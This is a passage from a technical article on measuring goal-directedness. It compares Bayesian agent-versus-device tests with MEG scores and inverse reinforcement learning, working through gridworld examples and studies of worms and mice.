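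| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.47 |

The detour takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, but it is stronger evidence of a goal than the straight path. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and a device that sees only one cell ahead would have to take different actions in the same context to get there. The straight path is short and simple enough for a device to imitate fairly well.

The wall-follower turns right whenever a wall is in front of it. Orseau and colleagues admit that one is tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", but think the temptation goes away once someone states the rule. (For this path the paper also prints a difference of 17.24, which does not match the other two figures. Even that would mean odds of about 30 million to 1 for the device.)

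Neither class of model fits random moves well. The paper lists how often the system took each action in each context, and these counts reproduce the figure of 141.64 exactly. The best-fitting error rate for an agent is about 0.6, and the device description is more probable, but only at 0.92.

### Agents that change their minds

The two rows for changing goals describe the same path, in which the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If each agent may have only one goal, every candidate agent makes a long run of mistakes, and the odds favour a device by about a trillion to 1. If agents may switch goals, the odds instead favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1.

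The *switching prior* does this by averaging over sequences of goals instead of single goals. After each step t, the weight of each goal becomes

t/(t + 1) × (its posterior weight after that step) + 1/(t + 1) × (its starting weight)

The second term gives every goal some probability, so the probability of a goal whose predictions have been poor can rise quickly when the system starts to pursue it. The chance of a switch falls as the record grows. If the system never switches, allowing for switches lowers the model's log likelihood by at most ln(t + 1) nats, or about 4.1 after 60 steps.

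Orseau and colleagues use the version of the mixture that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) developed for data compression in *Context Tree Switching*. Veness, Ng and colleagues prove that over n steps with m switches among N models, the mixture's code length is at most (m + 1) × (log₂ N + log₂ n) bits longer than that of the best sequence of models. For one switch among four goals in 60 steps, the bound is 15.8 bits, or 11 nats. The path in the experiment gained 62 nats from switching, which far exceeds this penalty. Adding up every possible sequence directly would take N^n terms, whereas their algorithm needs a number of operations proportional to n × N.

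Orseau and colleagues could not combine switching with the exact average over error rates, so they averaged over 50 fixed values of ε. The resulting posterior also shows when each goal becomes plausible. After the turn, it stays spread across goals for a while, and it concentrates on the green balloon only once the system has entered the middle corridor.

The calculation that favoured "device" in the fixed-goal row was correct, but it compared devices with the wrong set of agents. The probability of "device" always depends on which agents are included in the comparison.

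### How the prior can decide the verdict

The simplest prior gives the two classes equal probability. If an observer instead starts out believing that only one system in a thousand is an agent, the agent class's lead shrinks by ln 999 = 6.9 nats. The straight path to the magenta balloon had a lead of 6.85 nats, so this observer would end up undecided about a path that Orseau and colleagues call strongly agent-like.

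Weights inside a class matter just as much. In the device mixture, each context has its own unknown probabilities, so the observer has to learn separately in every context that the system is reliable. The agent mixture has a single error rate for the whole path. Suppose devices also had one error rate, along with one fixed table of responses. The negative log probability of circling under the device mixture would then be 4 × ln 4 for the four table entries that matter plus ln 26 for the error rate, or 8.8 nats instead of 18.1. This reduction of 9.3 nats is larger than the agent mixture's lead on the straight path. The reduction for the straight path would probably be smaller, since a table explains its turns less well, but which mixture is favoured there may well depend on this choice.

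The example also has only four balloons and 24 contexts. To remove such limits, Orseau and colleagues consider the *Solomonoff prior*, which covers every device that a computer program can describe and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). If a 20-bit program describes the system correctly, the total log loss of the whole mixture exceeds that program's by at most 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats, however long the record becomes. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, but it formalises the idea that simpler descriptions deserve more weight.

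Counting any program as a device also blurs the distinction between agents and devices that the comparison is supposed to test. One such program is a planner, which takes a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent is therefore also a device, made up of the planner and a description of the goal. If the planner is 30 bits long, the evidence for an agent can never exceed 30 bits, or 21 nats, even if the system pursues its goal flawlessly for years.

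The *speed prior* reduces this problem by also penalising programs that take long to run, as planners usually do. But planning is built into the agent class and adds no penalty there, so a plain rule may now be penalised less if it is described as an agent with a reward for obeying that rule. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents further, for example by giving a reward of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ).

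Three invented examples illustrate the correction. In the first, a plain rule takes 20 bits to write, and its running time adds a penalty of 10. A reward for obeying that rule takes 25 bits, 5 more than the rule itself. The second system has a genuine goal that takes 20 bits to describe, while any device that behaves the same way needs at least 35. The third follows a rule that also takes 20 bits to write but is so slow to compute that its time penalty is 60.

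| Cost in bits | As a device | As an agent | As an agent, with the doubled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| Genuine goal | 35 | 20 | 40 |
| Short but slow rule | 80 | 25 | 50 |

The comparison selects the model with the lowest score. Without the correction, it classifies the plain rule as an agent. Doubling the penalty fixes that error, but the comparison then classifies the system with a genuine goal as a device, and it still classifies the slow rule as an agent. The factor of two is not derived from theory or data, and no single factor would be right for every system. The experiments used neither of these priors, so their results do not test the correction.

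### Rewards that copy the rule

McGregor and colleagues make a more general challenge from the same difficulty. They model an agent as a system trying to make some success event happen at least once in the environment it believes it is in. They prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only best behaviour for some combination of goal and environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the observed behaviour makes success permanently impossible. If behaviour that involves chance is optimal, the deterministic behaviours it mixes are equally good, so it is never the only best one.

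They call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues, since being optimal for something does not distinguish agents from non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the more technical companion paper, questions whether the two can be distinguished in this way even in principle.

The theorem is correct about which descriptions exist, but the Bayesian comparison depends on how many bits each description takes. A reward for doing exactly what the system does has to contain the whole rule, so under an even-handed prior it takes at least about as many bits as the device. It therefore can't give the agent class a convincing lead, but it can limit the device's lead, just as the planner limits the agent's. If the extra instruction "reward this" takes 5 bits, no record could favour the device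 by more than about 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1.

The odds in the gridworld reached hundreds of millions to 1 because the agent class excluded such rewards. An observer who wants decisive answers must make a similar exclusion, or at least give these rewards very little weight, and must be able to defend that choice. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent by such a belief would often, if ever, be fruitful. They also acknowledge that their framework lacks a way to say which attributions are better than others.

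### Constant rewards

Another objection is that a constant reward should always have the highest posterior probability, since it makes every policy optimal and a simplicity prior would give it a large weight. On this view, the method worked only because the list of candidate rewards didn't include a constant one.

The formula shows that a constant reward explains patterned behaviour poorly, even though it permits any behaviour. All four actions tie for best, so each gets a quarter of the probability and the model predicts only at chance. For the 25 steps of circling, its penalty is 25 × ln 4 = 34.7 nats, compared with 18.1 for the devices. For 25 faultless steps to a balloon, its penalty is again 34.7 nats, compared with 4.6 for the agent with the right goal. As printed, the formula adds a further ln(T + 1) nats to the constant reward's penalty, because it reserves some probability for mistakes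 even when no action would be a mistake.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a similar case, a mouse in a maze with no cheese. All strategies are then equally good for getting cheese, so they argue that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from pursuing it. They are right, but a hypothesis that fits every path equally well gets no support from any of them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prove a corresponding result for MEG, that a system always scores zero for a utility it cannot affect.

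The objection does hold for behaviour that really is random. Suppose we add a constant reward to the four balloons, with a weight of one fifth, and let it predict exactly at chance. The negative log probability of the 100 random moves is then about 138.6 + 1.6 = 140.2 nats under the agent class, compared with 141.64 under the devices. This raises the probability of "agent" from 0.08 to about 0.8 for a system that moves at random. The remedy is to treat a constant reward as having no goal, as Oesterheld does, and not to count it in favour of agency.

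A reward that is constant except in one state can still make sharp predictions. The four balloon goals are of this kind, since each gives a reward for reaching one place and nothing anywhere else. Because later rewards count for less, such a goal favours the shortest routes to that place, so its predictions are sharp in every cell where the choice of action affects how soon the agent gets there.

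### Goals that nobody listed

One fair objection is that the experimenters picked the four goals by hand. Suppose the observer had instead allowed for a goal in any of 100 cells. The weight of the magenta balloon falls from 1/4 to 1/100, which lowers the agent class's score by at most ln 25 = 3.2 nats. Its lead on the straight path drops from 6.85 nats to about 3.6, or from odds of 940 to 1 to about 38 to 1. The lead would disappear only at roughly 3,800 equally weighted goals. The agent class can therefore keep its lead with a long list of goals, although the observer has to solve a separate decision problem for each one.

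Leaving out the right goal is a more serious problem, as the path with changing goals showed. It may also affect the result for the wall-follower, since none of the balloon goals involves walls. Adding a penalty for bumping into walls wouldn't help much, because in most cells two or more actions avoid a bump and the penalty treats them equally. A reward for going round the walls in one particular direction would predict the path well, but it would just restate the wall-following rule as a reward. The conclusion that the wall-follower is a device is probably right. With an unfamiliar system, though, the observer would have to search for the missing goal, and the only way to do that with this method is to try candidates.

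Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals can always be described more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or simply to stop being hungry. If these goals predict the same moves, dividing the prior among them leaves the total for the agent class unchanged. The comparison between agent and device is therefore unaffected, but it remains unclear which reward the system has. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since their subtitle is *A Relative Definition of Agency*.

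### False beliefs

The most serious objection is that real agents act on beliefs that may be false or incomplete. Their mistakes then follow a pattern, whereas the random-error model treats each mistake as independent of the others.

A driver passes ten junctions on the way to work, with three possible directions at each, and doesn't know about a short cut at the fourth. Every day the driver chooses a wrong direction there and the best direction at the other nine. The agent description fits best with an error rate of 0.1, split equally between the two wrong directions. Each day then adds 9 × −ln 0.9 for the correct turns and −ln 0.05 for the wrong one, 3.9 nats in all, to its negative log-likelihood. This daily addition never shrinks, however regular the driver is. A device description, which predicts each turn from the current junction, soon learns all ten turns, and its daily addition shrinks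 towards zero. After enough days the method will classify the driver as a device, although the driver obviously has a destination.

The general definition in *Agents and Devices* can handle this because it allows the agent's model of its environment to be imperfect, and even lets the agent update that model with Bayes' rule. Only the experiments assume that every candidate agent knows the true map. The observer could pair each goal with several possible maps, one of them without the short cut. Under that map, all ten of the driver's turns are the best ones. Allowing ten maps for each goal adds a one-time penalty of at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats, instead of 3.9 nats every day.

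Including beliefs in the model makes the judgement that a system is an agent more reliable, but it makes the inferred reward less certain. The same driver might know about the short cut and prefer the view from the main road, and the daily record would look no different. McGregor and colleagues argue more generally that we can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we already know its beliefs, and vice versa. Their framework therefore attributes a goal and an environment together. Many such pairs generally fit any given behaviour, and they can differ greatly.

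One could try to narrow the choice by looking inside the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes earlier work on interpreting a system's internal states as beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) extends this work to systems that act towards a goal without seeing the whole state of their environment. The interpretation must be consistent over time, so the state after an input must represent the Bayesian update of the belief represented by the state before it. This rules out some interpretations, but McGregor and colleagues report that the conditions for a consistent one are fairly weak, and that where one exists it is not unique.

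## Testing whether an inferred reward predicts actions

In the second test, an observer takes a reward, either guessed or inferred by IRL, works out how a system pursuing it would act, and checks how well this predicts the system's actual behaviour. This test doesn't require a rival class of devices. To score the predictions, the observer must assume how competently the system pursues the reward and choose a baseline for comparison.

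MEG can be used to answer both questions. MacDermott and colleagues based it on Dennett's intentional stance. In a Markov decision process, their *utility function* is the total undiscounted reward over an episode of fixed length.

### One prediction for each level of skill

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

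The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't specify how good it is at getting cheese, so MEG covers every average utility that some policy could attain, which here means everything from −1 to 1. For each level, it uses the policy with the highest entropy, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For example, many policies have an average utility of 0.6. One of them goes to the cheese 95% of the time when it is on the left and 65% when it is on the right, and has an average entropy of 0.42 nats. MEG instead uses the policy that goes to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, because its entropy of 0.50 nats is the highest possible at this level. The policies selected for all the levels make up the *maximum entropy policy set*.

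The score is the predictive accuracy of the best member of this set, compared with guessing uniformly:

MEG(π) = the maximum, over policies p in the set, of the expected value under π of Σ [log p(action | situation) − log(1/number of actions)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For the 80% mouse, the best predictor in the set is the 80% policy itself:

- its expected log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
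- a uniform guess has a log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69
- the difference is 0.19 nats

A mouse that always gets the cheese can be predicted perfectly, with a log probability of 0, so it scores 0.69. The score rises slowly at first:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, in nats | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

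MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. At 0.19 nats a run, the odds against random movement reach 1,000 to 1 after about 36 runs on average.

In the first column, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores as high as one that seeks it, because the set also includes policies that do worse than chance. The paper accepts this because a system is unlikely to do so badly by accident. For readers who disagree, it suggests making the score negative when the system does worse than a random policy.

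### The rationality parameter

A Markov decision process has exactly one maximum entropy policy for each attainable utility. It is the soft-optimal policy with a weight of 1/β on the randomness bonus, where β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal one. A negative β gives a policy that tends to choose the worst actions. The whole policy set can therefore be searched by varying β alone.

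The best β is easy to find because the rate at which predictive accuracy improves as β increases is the system's average utility minus the average utility of the model with that β. The mouse averages 0.6. A model with β = 0 averages 0, so increasing β improves accuracy. At β = 1 the model averages 0.76, so decreasing β improves accuracy. At β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 the model also averages 0.6, and accuracy is at its maximum. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so any local maximum is the global maximum.

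The method finds the noisy agent that would do exactly as well as the system, then scores how well that agent predicts the system's individual actions. Two mice with the same success rate get the same score for this utility, even if one succeeds 95% of the time on the left and 65% on the right.

### What the score guarantees

The score is never negative, because uniform guessing is always in the policy set and scores zero. Its maximum is the sum of ln(number of actions) over all decisions, since no log probability exceeds 0. A system reaches the maximum if it always takes the uniquely best action. With 20 decisions among four actions, the maximum is 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 nats. Longer tasks have a higher maximum, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

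Multiplying the utility by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant, doesn't change the MEG score, because the most random policies at each level of expected utility stay the same. If a known utility is put directly into the formula for ordinary maximum entropy IRL, β is fixed at 1 and the result depends on the utility's scale. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the expected log probability would be −0.13, and doubling the utility would raise it to −0.018 even though the mouse's behaviour hadn't changed. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utility would lower it from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. In MEG, β can halve when the utility doubles, so the prediction stays the same.

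The third guarantee is that a system scores zero, whatever it does, on a utility it cannot affect. Every policy then has the same average utility, so only one level is attainable. The policy set contains only the most random policy at that level, which is the uniform policy, so the score is zero.

### When nobody knows the utility

An observer might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but have no clear idea in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues define the score for a class of utilities as the highest score of any utility in it. One natural class contains every utility that depends on a chosen set of target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves only three cases: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care.

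Since the score is a maximum, enlarging the class can never lower it. The lopsided mouse, with its 95% and 65%, shows what happens:

| What the utility may depend on | MEG, in nats |
|---|---|
| Where the cheese is | 0 |
| Whether the mouse gets it | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.27 |

In the last row, the best utility describes a mouse that cares a great deal about cheese on the left and much less about cheese on the right. This utility reproduces the mouse's probabilities exactly, so no larger class could score higher. But it now just restates the policy, like the log π reward. Once a class is large enough to do this for any policy, the score only measures how far the system's behaviour is from random and gives no evidence about its goals.

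The paper's remedy is to choose target variables that exclude the system's own actions. With an expressive enough class of utilities over its actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the paper warns against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. Excluding actions limits what a utility can explain. In the corridor, for example, no reward that depended only on the cell could make a soft-optimal agent press right nine times in ten everywhere. But leaving out the variable that the system's goal depends on makes the score misleadingly low. A low score therefore means a lack of evidence for a goal involving the chosen variables, and the system may still have a goal involving others.

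### A small experiment on a cliff

When the utility is unknown, the algorithm represents candidate utilities with a neural network. It repeatedly computes the soft-optimal policy for the current utility and β, then adjusts the utility and β to bring the model's behaviour closer to the system's. The algorithm may find only a locally optimal utility, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

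MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind blows it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, the agent knew the best actions but acted randomly a certain fraction of the time:

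| Fraction of random actions | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as expected. In the first row, the reward that the agent was built around predicts its actions far less well than some other utility does, so the utility with the highest score is not necessarily the one the system optimises. A likely reason for the gap is that this agent errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal agent avoids errors that lose a lot of reward. To match the agent's poor average reward, the model needs a low β, at which it predicts errors everywhere.

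In the second experiment the agent acted optimally, and the goal grew from one square to four:

| Goal squares | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The small rise at four squares goes against this trend. The score for the best utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the real utility does. In the first row, the utility found by the search scored lower than the environment's own reward, even though that reward also depends only on the state. The search evidently missed the best utility, so these figures are lower bounds.

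The experiments are tiny, and the paper warns that the computation may become intractable in larger environments. The computation also requires access to the environment, because the observer has to find out how well other policies would have done. The score depends on where the system spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different regions and get very different scores.

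### Mice without cheese, and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their criticism at MEG. Three of their cases involve goals that behaviour cannot affect. In the first, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse and can't move, so doing nothing is the best it can do. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is as good as any other in each case, so they worry that the definition would count random behaviour as goal-directed.

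The definition answers all three because every policy has the same average utility, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example, but they are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices lead to different states on the way. The theorem as stated covers only utilities that the decisions cannot causally influence, but its proof relies only on all policies doing equally well, which is still true of the black hole. The score could be positive if falling in sooner were better than falling in later, but the mouse would then have a goal it could pursue.

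The paper replies in a footnote that if every behaviour scores zero, then zero is also the highest possible score, and all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is correct but matters little, because a score of zero always means that the goal predicts actions no better than chance.

Their concern about confusing a goal with the ability to reach it is harder to dismiss. MEG allows for every level of skill, but it gives unskilled agents low scores. A mouse that desperately wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell, and finds it 60% of the time, scores 0.02. A capable mouse that barely wants the cheese gets the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures a system's abilities in controlled tests, then compares its behaviour with the best it could have achieved given those abilities. False beliefs cause a similar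 problem, because a mouse that is wrong about where the cheese is will look indifferent to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by judging an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the facts.

The definition doesn't specify how finely to describe the mouse's goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant goal only through some intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the distant goal. This is because each intermediate result can be given a utility equal to the average utility it leads to, which leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, and therefore the predictions too. A mouse that eats cheese only to stop being hungry will score at least as high for wanting cheese as for wanting to stop being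 hungry. The paper presents this as an advantage, since an observer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal. It is less of an advantage to someone who wants to predict what the mouse will do when offered bread, which may depend on which of the two it wants. When two versions of a goal predict different actions, the score can distinguish them, as it did in CliffWorld, where the narrower goal scored higher.

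Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid. Each can observe the other's decision, and they decide at the same time, so each decision influences the other. This creates a loop, which the causal diagrams behind MEG do not allow. If the mice compete, each also has to reason about what the other is thinking, for example whether a move away from the cheese is a bluff. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

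Dividing time finely enough partly solves this problem, because each mouse then reacts to the other's previous move and the loop disappears. The observer can treat the second mouse's habits as part of the first one's environment and compute a score as usual. But that score is valid only while the second mouse keeps its habits, and in a contest it has good reason to change them.

MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside the system could eventually work better than behavioural measures. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They concede that the choice of classifier may explain this result. It is also weak evidence against methods that examine what a network computes as it runs, because the classifier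 used only the raw weights.

### Scoring predictions on data the model hasn't seen

The mouse example takes the 80% as given, but an observer has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. The paper suggests averaging over the recorded runs and calls the result unbiased. This is true if the prediction is fixed in advance, but choosing the best β from the same runs biases the score upwards. If a mouse moves at random for ten runs, there is about a three in four chance that they won't split exactly five and five, in which case its score will be above zero. The bias is much worse with a flexible class of utilities.

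The standard protection against overfitting is to fit the reward to one part of the behavioural record and test how well it predicts actions in the rest. A reward fitted to chance patterns in the first part will predict the held-out actions poorly. Scientists usually test inverse reinforcement learning on animals this way, because they have no known reward to compare with the inferred one.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) did this with the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. Worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food move towards that temperature when placed on a surface that is warmer at one end. The experimenters put 80 to 150 worms at a time on surfaces with temperatures ranging from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, and tracked them for an hour.

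A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so the model's state consists of the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing. The behavioural model assumes that a worm left to itself keeps going in roughly the same direction, and that it pays a cost for departing from this drift. The best policy is then

π(s′ | s) ∝ (probability of drifting from s to s′) × exp(v(s′))

where v is the long-run value of a state. For example, if a worm is equally likely to drift into a warmer or a cooler state, and the warmer one is worth 1 more, it ends up in the warmer one 73% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the values that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring states, and calculated the reward from the values.

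They divided the record into nine equal parts, fitted the model to eight and scored its predictions of the next state on the ninth, repeating this for each part. A rival model whose state was the temperature alone predicted significantly worse (p = 0.0002), so fed worms apparently also use the temperature's rate of change. They used the same procedure to choose the strength of the penalty and the amount of noise, so the held-out data are not quite independent of the fitted model.

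The fitted values showed two patterns. In one, worms prefer to get warmer when below 20°C and cooler when above it. In the other, they move along a line of constant temperature. To check that neither pattern arose by chance, the team shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times while preserving their autocorrelation, and refitted the model each time. Both patterns were stronger in the real data than in the shuffled (p < 0.001). Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25°C and followed the fitted policy gathered around 20°C, as real worms do.

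None of these tests included a model that responds to temperature without having a reward. The temperature-only model has a reward too, and the shuffled records represent worms with no strategy, which is a much easier comparison to beat than a fixed rule. An earlier model, which the paper discusses, would have been suitable. In that model, worms alternate between straight runs and random turns, and the length of a run depends on the temperature, its rate of change and the temperature at which the worm grew up. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the shapes that different control rules would produce, but don't report how well this model predicts the held-out movements. They describe the strategy they found as proportional-derivative control, a standard engineering method used in devices such as temperature controllers.

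The study's best evidence that the model captures something real in the worm comes from genetically removing AFD, a pair of neurons known to respond to changes in temperature. In worms without these neurons, the fitted values no longer depended on the rate of temperature change, and the worms moved toward the cold. This supports the conclusion about what information fed worms use, but removing AFD would also have deprived a fixed rule of the same information.

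### Mice that change their minds

The behaviour of mice is harder to predict because their goals change. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, fit rewards that can switch during a trial or shift gradually with experience. They found a small set of objectives that mice switched between while hunting crickets, and tracked how rewards changed as mice learned a labyrinth with cues. In both cases, the models predicted actions held out from the fitting, and when run on their own they produced long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. The abstract mentions no rival model, with or without a reward.

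Running a model on its own is a stricter test than predicting one step at a time, because small errors can add up until the simulated animal does something no mouse would do. Passing this test still reveals little about the mechanism. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a deliberately absurd simulation in which he and three colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly. They trained a network to translate between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The result walks very much like a fly, but they call it "biologically meaningless".

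When studies of this kind name the models they compare against, these are often other reward models. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) divides an animal's path into segments with a separate reward for each, and predicts behaviour better than earlier methods for inferring changing rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) introduces a method called SWIRL, which lets rewards depend on what the animal did before and outperforms models without this memory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) outperforms SWIRL on data from ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth, where they could drink at one spot at most once every 90 seconds. Its average log-likelihood on test data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per step,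 the two models typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of about 52% and 48% respectively.

The winning model divides the mice's behaviour into seeking water, going home and exploring. The first two are plausible goals, but "explore" has no dominant target and predicts actions with less confidence, so it may be little more than a label for behaviour the other two don't explain. Similarly, adding memory to the reward, so that it depends on a mouse's last turn, could improve predictions simply because the mouse tends to alternate left and right turns out of habit.

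Some models of the same kind of behaviour have no reward. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* predicts a mouse's next choice from its recent ones, with no goal in the model. The best such models leave an uncertainty of about 1.24 bits per decision, which the paper offers as a benchmark for competing models. This equals 0.86 nats, higher than the 0.65 above, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A labyrinth has many dead ends where the only sensible move is to turn back, so the average depends heavily on which decisions one counts. A fair comparison would score both models on the same decisions by the same mice.

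*Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* comes close to providing a reward-free model for comparison. It fits small machines to the behaviour of mice choosing between two water ports. Each machine has a few internal states, which produce actions and change according to what the machine observes. One port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they occasionally swap. The machines were fitted to 126 recorded sequences and tested on another 33. They contain no reward, although the mice were clearly seeking water. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* gives the usual reason for wanting more than this, which is that a model of which action follows which describes an animal's behaviour without explaining it. But a reward explains the behaviour only if we can use it to do something that the description doesn't allow.

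Some work tests an inferred reward by using it to predict something other than behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice freely exploring an arena, treating each short movement as a state and the next movement as the action. It then compared these rewards with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The correlation was around 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in average dopamine levels. That is modest, but the reward was fitted to the movements without using the dopamine recordings. The result would be more informative alongside the same correlation for a simple table of how often each movement follows another.

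## When the two tests disagree

The Bayesian comparison weighs hypotheses and the test of predicted actions scores forecasts, but a marginal likelihood is itself a score for forecasts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a record is the probability of its first action, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For actions y₁ to yₙ and a class of models M (leaving out the inputs),

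log P(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = log P(y₁ | M) + log P(y₂ | y₁, M) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

Each term on the right is a one-step-ahead prediction. It weights the members of the class based on earlier actions, not on the action being predicted. When Orseau and colleagues compare devices with agents, they therefore compare two running totals of such predictions.

### Marginal likelihood as cross-validation

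Cross-validation is the held-out scoring that Yamaguchi and colleagues used on their worms. Its most thorough form, leave-p-out, holds out every possible set of p of the n observations in turn, fits the model to the rest each time, and averages the log probabilities the model gives to the held-out observations. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) prove that the log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages for every p from 1 to n.

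Three choices are enough to check this. Suppose an animal turns left, left and right, and the observer treats every probability of turning left as equally likely beforehand. After t choices, of which l were left, the predicted probability of another left is (l + 1)/(t + 2). The record therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and its logarithm is −2.485. Cross-validation gives the same total:

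| Choices used for training | Probabilities given to the held-out choices | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 three times | −0.693 |
| 1 | 2/3 twice, 1/3 four times | −0.868 |
| 2 | 1/2 twice, 1/4 once | −0.924 |
| Sum | | −2.485 |

This identity holds only for models in which the order of the observations carries no information. The model here meets that condition, but the switching prior does not, because it makes an early change of goal more probable than a late one. The chain rule holds in both cases.

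The first row of the table involves no training, so it scores only the prior. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in a marginal likelihood come from predictions made after training on an average of less than 5% of the data. In one example, they generated 100 noisy points from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. With a very vague prior on the coefficients, the constant had a higher marginal likelihood than the line (−158.8 against −160.8). When they trained on at least ten points before scoring any predictions, the line scored higher (−150.9 against −153.8). They recommend this initial training for evaluating models in general.

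This remedy can discard the evidence about whether a system has a goal. Suppose a courier passes ten junctions on the shortest route to a known address, with four ways to go at each, and makes no mistakes in 100 trips. The agent description has one unknown error rate. The device description has the same unknown error rate plus a table with one response for each junction, which allows 4^10 (about a million) possible tables. The odds favour the agent by about a million to 1, because the address predicts the turns before anyone has observed them, while the table has to be filled in from the observed trips. By the hundredth trip the table is complete, and both descriptions give each turn a probability of about 0.999. An observer who used the first ten trips only for training would find no difference between the descriptions.

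*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) explains why both answers can be right. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under a model before the model was fitted to them, which suits it to testing hypotheses. It can rank models in the opposite order from how well they predict further data once fitted. The paper's example of a hypothesis test is the irregularity in Mercury's orbit. General relativity allowed hardly any other orbit, so the observed one supports it far more strongly than it supports an undiscovered planet, which could have explained many orbits. The courier's address is favoured for the same reason.

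### Where the tests part

The two tests differ in what they do with the arithmetic they share. The right-hand column covers both MEG and held-out scoring.

| | Bayesian comparison | Test of predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown reward and error rate | Averages over them | Picks the values that fit best |
| Prior weights | Can decide the answer | Play no part once the candidate rewards are chosen |
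| Yardstick | A rival class of devices | Uniform guessing, or a rival model |
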